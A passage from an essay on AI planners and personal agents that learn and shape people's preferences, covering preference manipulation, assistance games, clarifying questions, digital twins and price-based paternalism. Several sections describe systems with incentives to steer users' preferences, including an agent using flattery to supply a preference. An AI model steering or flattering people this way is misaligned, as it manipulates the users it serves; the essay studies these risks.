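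That last finding is a reason not to use satisfaction as a check. If a planner asked participants afterwards whether the advice had been good for them, the worse advice would have scored higher. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare responses after reading them, resembles scoring everything by the preferences a person ends up with. They think this gives a system even more freedom to influence people than scoring each day by that day's preferences, because it ignores the person's earlier preferences.

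Evidence on dependence is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but people chose how long to talk. Longer use may therefore not have caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have talked longer because the chatbot comforted them.

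### Scoring by the original preferences

One way to counter the planner's influence on what people want is to score every outcome by the preferences a person had at the start. Steering Ana towards clips then scores 280, while leaving her with her books scores 500, so the planner leaves her with her books. The rule also appeals to people who think a system should do what its user asked for.

The rule prevents the opera lessons for the same reason. It can also lock people into whatever preferences they have when the planner first measures them. If a firm had already steered Ana to clips before that measurement, the rule would treat clips as the standard. If she later drifted back to books by herself, the planner would have a reason to steer her to clips again. Measuring her preferences again each year wouldn't necessarily help, because she might repeat the preference that the planner had maintained.

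The rule doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would be unhappy as one and come to hate poetry. A system that scores outcomes by his original preferences would push him into the life of a poet and keep him there, however miserable he became by his own later standards.

### Penalising departures from natural development

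In a second approach, the planner estimates what a person's preferences would have been on each day if it had done nothing, and scores outcomes by those preferences. This allows for changes in preferences that would have happened without the planner.

Suppose Ana, left alone, would start to value clips at 6 after 50 days, while books stayed at 5. The planner can support this change when it comes. Fifty days of books followed by fifty of clips score 250 + 300 = 550. Early steering scores 10 for the first ten days, 120 for the next forty days of clips at 3, and 300 for the last fifty, for a total of 430. The rule therefore avoids the lock-in without rewarding the planner for steering.

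It would still push the poet into poetry if he would have kept his ambition without the planner. A stricter version has the planner maximise satisfaction without altering the course of anyone's preferences at all. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the planner could meet this limit only by doing nothing. Both versions also give up the hope that a system might help people develop better than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

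The baseline poses a further problem for an economic planner. Parson's Price Max sets every price, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean. For Pigovian Max, the natural candidate is leaving the price that buyer and seller agreed, but firms would still be advertising under that baseline. If a video company would have steered Ana to clips anyway, the rule counts the result as her natural development and would penalize a planner for trying to shield her from the company.

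### Removing the incentive to influence

Another way to stop the planner from steering is to make steering unprofitable by its own measure. Steering costs Ana something at first and pays off later, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead won't do it. Over T days, steering beats books when

10 × 1 + (T − 10) × 9 > 5T

which is true when T is more than 20. A planner that looks 15 days ahead leaves her alone.

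But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust next month. A system with a horizon shorter than a month will use the headline every time, while a longer horizon may teach it not to. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They found no horizon length that removes every incentive to influence people, and they warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really as short as its designers intended.

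A planner for a whole economy also needs foresight for some of its work. One that looked only 15 days ahead would never recommend a pension. The planner might be able to use a short horizon for people's tastes and a long one for their money, but saving for old age changes people's tastes too.

### Requiring approval before and after

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule for when a system may influence what a person wants. A policy passes if every version of the person, one for each state of mind θ she could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version of her without becoming worse for another.

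The clips fail this test, since the original Ana scores them at 280 against 500. Like Pareto optimality, the rule is cautious because anyone who loses has a veto. Here that includes people Ana might become but never does. In several of the examples, doing nothing was again the only policy that passed. But doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a drinker who is content with his drinking can veto any help that his sober self would have been grateful for.

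The opera lessons also fail on these numbers, but here the rule can be repaired. The 280 counts only Ana's daily enjoyment, and she may also want to become someone who loves opera. If that is worth more than 220 to her, she approves of the lessons before they begin. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that such preferences are essential. They distinguish wanting to have a certain preference from caring about how one comes to have it. Ana might be happy to come to love opera through lessons, but object if the same change came through a feed that somebody had secretly adjusted.

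A planner could therefore tell Ana how it expects a policy to change her, ask whether she wants that, and ask again after the change. It should give most weight to her first answer, because successful steering almost automatically makes people approve of it afterwards, as the flattered participants showed. An objection after the change is still informative, and the planner should then reverse the policy if it still can.

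Most adults could answer such a question about opera or clips. The method works less well for changes that a person can't imagine beforehand, such as having a child. It also relies on answers that earlier influence may have shaped. A woman whose family has taught her that education isn't for women may refuse the lessons, and Franklin and colleagues would have to treat her refusal as a preference about her own development, even though it may come from the kind of influence they want to rule out.

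Children can't approve in advance of how their upbringing will change what they want. A boy who hates reading will not agree to become a reader, and his gratitude at thirty can't be the whole justification for teaching him, since a boy raised in a cult may be just as grateful. We judge the two upbringings differently partly because the reader can later find arguments against his teachers. A planner that subsidises schoolbooks could apply the same standard and favour influences that leave people better able to reject those influences later.

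## Learning by asking: what conversation adds to behavioural data

Parson suggests that a personal agent could question people as well as watch them. He compares this to a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for keeping AI assistants from making serious mistakes on people's behalf.

Engineers usually give an AI system an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. If they leave something out, a more capable system can do more damage. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes instead to build a system whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, and which starts out uncertain about what they are. It treats everything the person does or says as evidence about those preferences. If it put the probability that Ana wanted pizza at 70 per cent, it would have a reason to ask her and to change course if she objected, whereas a system that was certain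 would have no reason to do either.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. In symbols, it is

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have, and θ is the one she actually has. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and her preferences. P₀ gives the starting probabilities, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

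Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating both purchases and answers to questions as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in the best joint strategy using only the current state and these probabilities.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, her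 favourite option, she gets 1.04. The robot infers that she clearly prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

People who know that a planner is learning from them may act in ways meant to teach it. Ana might cook on an evening when she would rather not, to show the planner that she wants to become someone who cooks. A planner that assumed she cooked because she felt like it would overestimate how much she enjoys cooking. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that in the best solutions to larger games, the human taught the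 robot, and the robot achieved more for her by interpreting her actions as teaching. Their method also doesn't require the human to choose perfectly.

When a planner serves millions of people and adds up their welfare, Ana can gain by claiming that a late bus is worth £100 to her when it is worth £10. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which several people show their preferences by choosing, and a robot then maximises their total welfare. Anyone who makes a misleading choice has to live with it, which reduces the temptation to mislead, but nothing similar discourages a misleading statement. The planner can therefore trust what Ana says more when it is choosing among things for her alone than when her answers affect her share of something scarce.

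Early assistance games had only about ten possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a method that worked with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in an environment where an assistant helps someone build things. The number of possible values may therefore be less of an obstacle than the assumption that the human knows θ. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also still applies when the planner asks questions, so the planner has to assume something about how accurately people answer.

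### What a question is worth

Answering questions takes time, so a personal agent needs a way to decide when to ask. Suppose it is booking a journey for a traveller and thinks an hour of her time is equally likely to be worth £10 or £30 to her. A faster train saves an hour and costs £18 more.

On average her hour is worth £20, so booking the faster train without asking gains £2. If the agent asks and she answers correctly, it books the faster train only when her hour is worth £30. That gains £12 half the time and nothing the other half, or £6 on average. The question is worth the difference, £4.

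If one answer in five is wrong, there is still a 20 per cent chance that her hour is worth £10 when she says £30. Her hour is then worth £26 on average, and taking the train gains her £8. She says £30 half the time, so the average gain is £4 and the question is worth £2. If two answers in five are wrong, the question is worth nothing, because her hour is still worth £18 on average after she says £10, and the agent has no reason to turn the train down.

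In general,

value of a question = average of the best gain after each answer − best gain without asking

The agent should ask a person a question if the expected benefit of her answer outweighs the trouble of giving it. A question that takes £3 worth of her attention can be worth asking if her answers are reliable, but not if one in five is wrong.

An answer can also be very informative but useless. If the faster train cost only £8 more, the agent would book it whether her hour was worth £10 or £30. Asking her would remove all its uncertainty about the value of her time without changing the booking. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

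One system generates several guesses about what the user means, simulates how she would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the question. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less when set to reason more. Language models played all the users, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

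Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for corrections. Suppose the traveller can cancel the faster train for £1, and answering a question takes attention she values at £1. If the agent books first, she keeps the ticket when her hour is worth £30 and cancels when it is worth £10, for an average gain of £5.50. If the agent asks first, the average gain is £6 minus £1 for her attention, or £5. For cheap and reversible decisions, a planner may learn more efficiently by acting and letting people object. Pensions are different because nobody can undo thirty years of saving too little.

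The answer is worth more if the agent can reuse it. Over 40 journeys, a reliable answer about the value of an hour is worth £160, as long as an hour is worth the same on each journey. That may not hold, since people are in more of a hurry to get to a job interview than to go on holiday. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests choosing the question according to what the system doesn't know. If an assistant doesn't know a person's habits, it can ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it knows her habits but not the situation, it can ask whether she is working on the screen now.

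### Past choices against written instructions

The planner needs to know whether people's words or their past choices better predict what they will choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI system how to choose for them. They could receive money from the AI's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either the first set of choices or the instructions, and compared its predictions with the new choices.

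| What the predictor received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| The 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of the AI | 75% |

The AI was more accurate with the choices than with the instructions, but only by three points. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. The first row shows that an AI with no information about the person was already right roughly two-thirds of the time, so much of the 74 per cent reflects information about people in general rather than about her.

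Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of writing instructions. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while those the AI wrote from their choices averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. The gap was widest for people who often showed patterns like the common ratio effect, perhaps because their preferences take more words to describe.

These averages don't apply to everyone. Choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. When participants had to pick one source for the AI to use, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance. A planner therefore can't rely on Ana to tell it whether her instructions or her choices are the better guide.

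The experiment measured how well the AI matched people's choices, which is different from how well it served them. Suppose Ana tells the AI to always take the lottery with the higher average payment, but breaks this rule in two of her 13 choices because she is bored. An AI that follows her rule scores 11 out of 13, while one that copies her lapses could score 13. If she would call the lapses mistakes, the AI with the lower score served her better. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often revised their choices when they saw a conflict with a rule they had accepted.

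When the two sources disagreed, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a check, did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think that differences in training may explain this. Whether to go by a person's words or her behaviour is one of the central questions a planner faces about her welfare, and here the answer depended on which company's model the researchers used.

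### Questions that adapt to the answers

Nobody asked the participants what their written instructions meant, as someone would in a conversation, and a good interviewer might have learned more from them. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions people who are deciding how to invest, choosing each question based on their earlier answers. It keeps 200 guesses about how much weight a person gives to things such as risk, fees and sustainability, and uses each answer to update how probable those guesses are. It can ask the person to compare two portfolios, say which of two aims matters more, or confirm a firm rule. It can also interpret remarks in the person's own words.

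The researchers tested GUIDE on five imaginary investors, including a cautious retiree and a young risk-taker. They scored each recommended portfolio by the investor's hidden preferences and measured regret, which is how far it fell short of the best of 75 portfolios. After one round of questioning, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five rounds it was 0.038. For some investors, the recommendations got worse again as the questions continued.

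A language model played each investor, answering from a list of weights that the researchers had written. GUIDE represents what a person wants as a sum of weighted scores, and the imaginary investors' hidden preferences had the same form. A real retiree might care about fees only when markets are falling, or might not have thought about fees at all. Tiwari and colleagues call for tests with people. So far, the results show only that GUIDE can recover preferences that already exist and take a form it can represent.

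### Preferences that people have yet to form

Many people can't answer a question about a feature they have never heard of. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. She knows her size and budget, but not that some boots run narrow, or that the depth of the ridges on the sole affects where she can walk safely. Asking her what depth she prefers is useless until somebody explains why it matters.

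They model this with a preference state Sₜ, the set of features on which the person has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. It starts small and grows when the AI system gives the right kind of help:

| Kind of feature | Example | What helps her form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| She already knows what she wants | Price | A question |
| She knows it when she sees it | Neckline | Examples to compare |
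| She lacks the background knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after reading an explanation. They differed in which features they found easy or hard. The study was small, and it counted any written preference without checking whether the person still held it a week later or was pleased with the sweater.

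The researchers then built a test with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. The AI system talked with a shopper for five turns, then searched a catalogue and recommended five items. It succeeded if the shopper picked the item that matched her full preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it was given those preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to help the shopper discover them. No model got above 56 per cent on this second version of the task in any category.

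The models could search well, but they taught the shoppers very little. Although they asked many questions and showed examples, the typical conversation contained no technical explanations. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. Replacing the models' descriptions of examples with descriptions that mentioned every feature in the catalogue raised one model's success rate from 36 to 46 per cent.

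These simulated shoppers are simpler than real ones in a way that matters for welfare, because each starts with a target item that determines every preference she will ever form. If her target is made of viscose, teaching her about fabric can only reveal that she wanted viscose, and even a slanted explanation can't make her want lyocell. Saracay and colleagues call this constructing preferences, but in the model it is closer to uncovering them. They acknowledge that the model also assumes she never changes her mind. Their test can therefore show that an AI system explains too little, but not whether it has talked someone into something.

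### When the question shapes the answer

With real people, the questioning can change the result. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. In another example of anchoring, those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10.

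Both groups asked for more money to hear longer noises, so each student's answers were consistent with each other, but their general level was arbitrary. A planner that only checked Ana's answers for consistency would therefore miss this problem. If it asks whether she would pay £3 to be nudged into cooking, and then asks what a home-cooked supper is worth to her, the £3 may influence every figure she gives afterwards.

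The order of questions can also affect the answers. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first, but when the question about dating came first, students who dated more said they were much happier. Later research found that such effects are usually much smaller. A planner should still avoid asking about Ana's blood pressure just before asking how much she enjoys pizza, since the first question could influence her answer to the second.

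Asking for a different kind of answer can reverse a person's ranking of two options. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people two gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. This is awkward for a planner that works through prices, because "Which would you rather have?" and "What is it worth to you?" can give opposite rankings.

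Saracay and colleagues draw on 1991 work on eliciting values by Baruch Fischhoff, who contrasted two views of such findings. On one view, people have a value for nearly everything, and a bad question distorts it. On the other, they have firm values only for basic or familiar matters and work out the rest when asked. Ana surely has a settled view about pizza, but she is much less likely to have one about how much income at seventy she would give up for a shorter commute at forty, which a planner would also want to know.

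### Helping someone form a preference

If Ana has no view yet, the personal agent can't avoid influencing the one she forms, but it can still help her form a preference without supplying one. Suppose she is choosing walking boots, and the agent tells her that wide boots cause fewer blisters on long descents, cost £15 more and feel clumsy on rock. She can check these facts and decide how much blisters matter to her. If the agent instead tells her that serious walkers like her always buy wide boots, it is supplying the preference and using flattery to encourage her to accept it.

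Most cases fall between these. A boot might have forty features, and an agent that explains five of them affects which ones she will care about. Even if everything it says is true and relevant, explaining a different five could have led her to choose different boots. The agent can reduce this influence by explaining the features that most often matter to people who have used the product, and by telling her there are others.

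A planner can measure some of the remaining influence by varying the conversation at random. Suppose half of a large group hears about the cost of a pension before its benefits, and the other half hears the benefits first. If 40 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second want to save more, then at least 20 per cent of people have a preference that depends on the order. The planner can't tell from this who they are, but it could ask Ana again a few months later in the opposite order and treat her answer as settled only if it stays the same.

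People are poor judges of how well the conversation went. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions from language models can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. An agent that asked thoughtful questions and then ignored the replies might still leave Ana satisfied. To test for this, the planner could occasionally show her a recommendation that doesn't fit what she said and see whether she objects.

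Sometimes the conversation should end without an answer. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* points out that a person may find several options equally acceptable, or may have no fixed preference. An agent that keeps asking until she picks one may record a guess as a fact about her welfare. In Thoma's example of the two flats, there was no fact yet about which was better for the person. The agent could help her think about both and then record that she decided on one, not that she had preferred it all along. If she later wants to switch, the planner has less reason to treat the change as a lapse.

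### Whether values exist before people trade

Followers of Hayek can take this evidence further. The economist James Buchanan, who shared much of Hayek's outlook, argued in *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence* (1982) that people discover what they will choose by choosing. An economist can write down a utility function that fits their choices afterwards, but no such function exists beforehand for a planner to consult. On this view, even a perfectly informed planner couldn't calculate what a market would produce, because part of the information doesn't exist until people trade.

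Buchanan's claim is stronger than the claim that much of what people know is tacit, or hard to put into words. Ana may be able to tell good bread by squeezing the loaf but not be able to say what she feels for. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that preferences can be tacit too, since people's choices conveyed more than their instructions did. A planner can learn some tacit preferences by showing Ana examples and letting her pick. But if Buchanan is right, some of the preferences it is looking for don't exist, even tacitly.

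More data would not answer Buchanan, because his claim concerns information that nobody has yet produced. In his lecture slides *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, Naidu argues that records of individual transactions and new models of human behaviour have changed the old debate about planning. Gmeiner and Harper likewise observe that Mises's and Hayek's arguments don't take account of modern technology. These are good replies to someone who says that the planner can't collect or process enough information, which is a different objection from Buchanan's.

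A better reply is that people must have some values before they choose, because their earlier choices help to predict later ones. Thirteen lottery choices raised the accuracy of predictions from 65 to 74 per cent, and they would not have helped if people made up their values afresh each time. But the improvement was modest and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so this is weak evidence about what someone would pay for a product that hasn't been invented.

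The planner can also make its questions more like trades. Ellis and Huang paid people according to their choices, and Bursztyn and colleagues used real money when asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave a social network. Buchanan could accept these as real choices, even though no market offers them. His objection applies more strongly to a hypothetical question about a holiday ten years from now, because it is much further from a choice.

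Parson's favoured design, Pigovian Max, already avoids much of the problem because people still trade with each other. He also suggests it could run small experiments, encouraging firms to offer something new at a favourable price to see whether people want it. Price Max depends more on predicting what people would have paid, so Buchanan's argument is a further reason to prefer the Pigovian design.

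Even if values arise only in exchange, they aren't necessarily a good measure of welfare. A drinker who buys a fourth glass makes a real trade, but he may regret it in the morning.

### Simulated stand-ins for people

A planner could ask far more questions if a computer model answered some of them on Ana's behalf. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the models gave the same answers as the people about 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did.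 The models were less accurate in economic games, where participants decided how to divide money or whether to trust a stranger.

Later researchers called such models digital twins. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies comparing people with models built from their earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers.

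The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can get many answers right by predicting what most people would say. The AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment correctly predicted 65 per cent of choices without knowing anything about the person. Predictions like these don't raise the correlation, which measures whether the model can tell who will answer higher or lower than others. A good average may be enough for a planner to set a general tax, but to adjust prices for Ana, it needs to know how she differs from other people.

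Peng and colleagues also found that the twins worked better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Parson would let voters give extra weight to the worst off, who may be the people a planner using such twins would model least accurately. The planner could give a poor man's welfare twice the usual weight but base its estimate of that welfare largely on people richer than him.

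Whether a stand-in is useful depends on the decision. In the train example, its answer could change the booking only if it were right more than 60 per cent of the time about the value of the traveller's hour, however accurate it was on other questions. A stand-in also can't supply experience the person hasn't had. A model built from an interview with Ana at thirty can estimate what she would say about retirement, but its only evidence about how retirement will feel is what she said in that interview.

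Simulated stand-ins are safer for planning questions than for answering them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system already simulates a person's possible replies to decide whether a question is worth her time, and if it is, asks her. If the simulation is wrong, the planner may waste a minute of Ana's time or miss a useful question, but it still records only her own answers.

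## What would keep the model the person's own

A system could build a model entirely from Ana's own answers and still describe somebody she doesn't recognise. Parson requires the model to be the person's own vision of their welfare, but he doesn't explain how anyone would check this. Four tests seem to matter:

- Origin: the system built the model from attitudes the person actually has.
- Endorsement: the person accepts the model when they see it.
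- Independence: the system did not produce that acceptance.
- Correction: the person can change the model, and the change affects the prices they pay.

The origin test is stricter than it looks. Economists often judge welfare by "latent" preferences that people's inconsistent choices fail to express. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a dilemma for this approach. If latent preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of somebody who makes an odd choice between lotteries. If they are only what the person would want in other circumstances, they may not be the person's own. For example, a blood test might do Ana good, but she wouldn't want it if she were fully informed, because she would already know the result.

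Her solution is to start from what people want for its own sake, which she calls their direct desires. Ana's might include rest, health and money to travel. A planner using a model built from these could correct Ana about whether pizza leaves her rested, but it couldn't decide that rest doesn't matter.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose Ana's personal agent concludes from ten years of purchases and several candid conversations that she buys expensive coats mainly to impress her sister. The agent is right, but Ana sees this in the model and rejects it. If she admits the motive but doesn't want it to count, her rejection improves the model, which should describe her welfare and not just her motives. If she denies the motive, the planner should leave it out when setting charges or discounts for her own good, even though the agent is right. Ana may lose some useful help, but the planner won't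 charge her because of a judgement about herself that she rejects. Peter Railton's condition, that something can be good for a person only if it could attract them, doesn't settle the matter, because Ana might accept the description on reflection.

Suppose a man's agent describes him as a disciplined, cultured person who would rather hear a string quartet than watch football. He is delighted with the description. The planner makes concerts cheaper and football more expensive, but he keeps paying for football.

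The man's delight in the model is weak evidence that it is his own. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, and told each of them it was an individual one. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. An agent could test the man's approval by showing him his own model alongside those of several strangers. If he can't pick out his own, his approval has little to do with what it contains.

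The last case is a man who has enjoyed wine with friends for twenty years and then converts to a religion that forbids alcohol. The old model came from his own attitudes, and he would have endorsed it last month. He now asks his agent to treat sobriety as one of his main aims. A program that gives equal weight to each of the past 200 weeks would still, a year later, draw 74 per cent of its evidence from before his conversion. It might treat his abstinence as a run of unusual weeks and make wine cheaper to restore his old habit. For his correction to have any effect, the program must immediately give more weight to what he says now than to his old purchases.

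| Model | Origin | Endorsement | Independence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model that Ana rejects | Passes | Fails | Nothing to test | Passes if the planner drops the motive |
| Flattering model | Fails | Passes | Fails if the flattery won him over | Passes, but he has no reason to use it |
| Convert's old model | Passed until he converted | Fails | Nothing to test | Passes if his new aims count at once |

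The convert's congregation influenced him, but the independence test covers only the planner's influence. Parson's separate condition about manipulation would apply if the congregation's leaders were trying to get his savings. The planner can follow the convert's new view of wine at once, since he can change his mind next week. If he also wants to give away his house, the planner has good reason to ask him again in a few months.

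Parson wants people to have some recourse when the planner gets things wrong, including an explanation of its decisions, independent review, and correction or compensation. The man with the flattering model would have these options but never use them. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often don't wish to choose, and that making them do so overrides that wish. Requiring everybody to inspect their model once a year would have this problem. A better arrangement would let Ana ignore her model if she likes, and have the agent raise a question only when her behaviour doesn't match it.

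### Prices and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A paternalist may overrule a person's view of what that good is, or may accept that view and interfere only with how the person pursues it. *Real Libertarians on Nudge*, course notes from Pomona College, distinguishes old paternalists, who try to improve people's lives even if those people don't see it as an improvement, from new paternalists, who try to help people get what they themselves most want. Parson's planner is a new paternalist, at least in intention.

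Parson thinks the danger is smaller because his planner can only change prices. It can make the drinker's next glass expensive but can't forbid it. He adds that this power could still be substantial, and individual prices make it more so. Suppose a glass costs £5 and the drinker would pay up to £8 for it. An extra charge of £3.01 would stop him as surely as a ban. If everyone paid the same charge, a friend who valued the glass at £10 would still buy one. But a planner that prices each transaction separately could, as Parson notes, know everybody's limit. It could then set each person's price a penny above that limit, so that nobody would drink even though drinking was allowed.

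The difference between a charge and a ban therefore depends on how the planner calculates the charge. If the charge equals the harm to himself that the drinker neglects, he can still buy the glass on an evening when its benefit to him outweighs both the price and the harm. If the planner instead sets the charge at whatever level produces the behaviour it wants, the charge works like a ban, even though he is formally free to pay it.

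Parson argues that price adjustments resemble a very thorough sales tax in form, and liberal democracies already accept sales taxes. But his planner adjusts prices mainly to change what people do, not to raise money. He worries that a planner allowed to correct pollution could easily move on to rewarding sociability, docility or piety. The convert might then pay less or more depending on which government is in power.

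### Opportunities instead of preferences

The economist Robert Sugden would avoid reconstructing people's preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposed an opportunity criterion, which counts a change as good for a person if it adds to their options and takes none away. As Thoma explains, Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens, not a government that acts on their behalf, so each citizen has to see that a proposal is in her interest. Ana can see that having more options is in her interest even if she has no idea what she will want next year, and the convert can see that it is in his both before and after his conversion.

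Suppose Ana has £100 a week to spend on pizza, at £12 each, and everything else. The table shows what she would have left under the £3 charge, with and without a fixed payment of £15 a week from the planner.

| Pizzas in the week | No charge | £3 charge | £3 charge and £15 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 | £115 |
| 5 | £40 | £25 | £40 |
| 7 | £16 | Can't afford them | £10 |

The charge alone reduces Ana's opportunities, so it is worse by the criterion. With the payment, she has more to spend if she buys fewer than five pizzas and less if she buys more than five. Neither set of options contains the other, so the simple criterion can't rank them. Most of a planner's decisions are like this, since nearly every tax takes some option away from somebody.

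A planner could get closer to Sugden's ideal by letting Ana decide whether to have the charge. This gives her an extra option at breakfast, but if she accepts, she has fewer options in the evening. Even with a voluntary charge, then, there is still a question of whether the planner is serving Ana as she is at breakfast or as she is in the evening.

Sugden maintains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that opportunity comes before welfare, and before particular parts of well-being such as health. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. They draw on self-determination theory, a psychological theory about people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. TikTok shows one difficulty with counting options. Its arrival seemed to give every student one more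 thing to do, yet many users would prefer a world without it. Sugden could answer that students also lost an option, a campus where nobody used the app. But the planner would then have to know which lost options matter to people, and so would need some of the model Sugden wanted to do without.

Thoma doubts Sugden needs to go so far. She accepts his criticism of economists who assume people have a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences, but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it. When it leaves pizza and cooking unranked, that may simply mean Ana's direct desires are too vague to rank them, which doesn't require a more rational Ana hidden inside her.

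Thoma sees a remaining problem with her own view, which is that it allows what philosophers call means paternalism. The planner accepts a person's ends but overrules their choice of how to reach them. Thoma asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, but not to people who are wrong about how to get it.

The answer depends on why we defer to people. If we defer to Ana because she usually knows best, that reason no longer applies when she has plainly misread a label. If we defer because her life is hers to run, we should also defer when she is wrong about how to get what she wants. In that case, the planner should tell her what the label says and let her decide, without adding a charge. On either view, it may charge her for harm to the river, because that charge isn't for her own good.

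### Whether better knowledge justifies more interference

Cass Sunstein thinks AI can help people choose without taking choices away from them. In several papers he defends "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome poor information and biases. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such systems can also preserve autonomy and respect dignity. An engine for Ana might work out what she would save by cooking and suggest a recipe for the vegetables in her fridge, without changing the price of pizza. But in *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2025) allows that choice engines might also consider harm to others and nudge or even require consumers to do the same, which would mean doing part of a planner's job.

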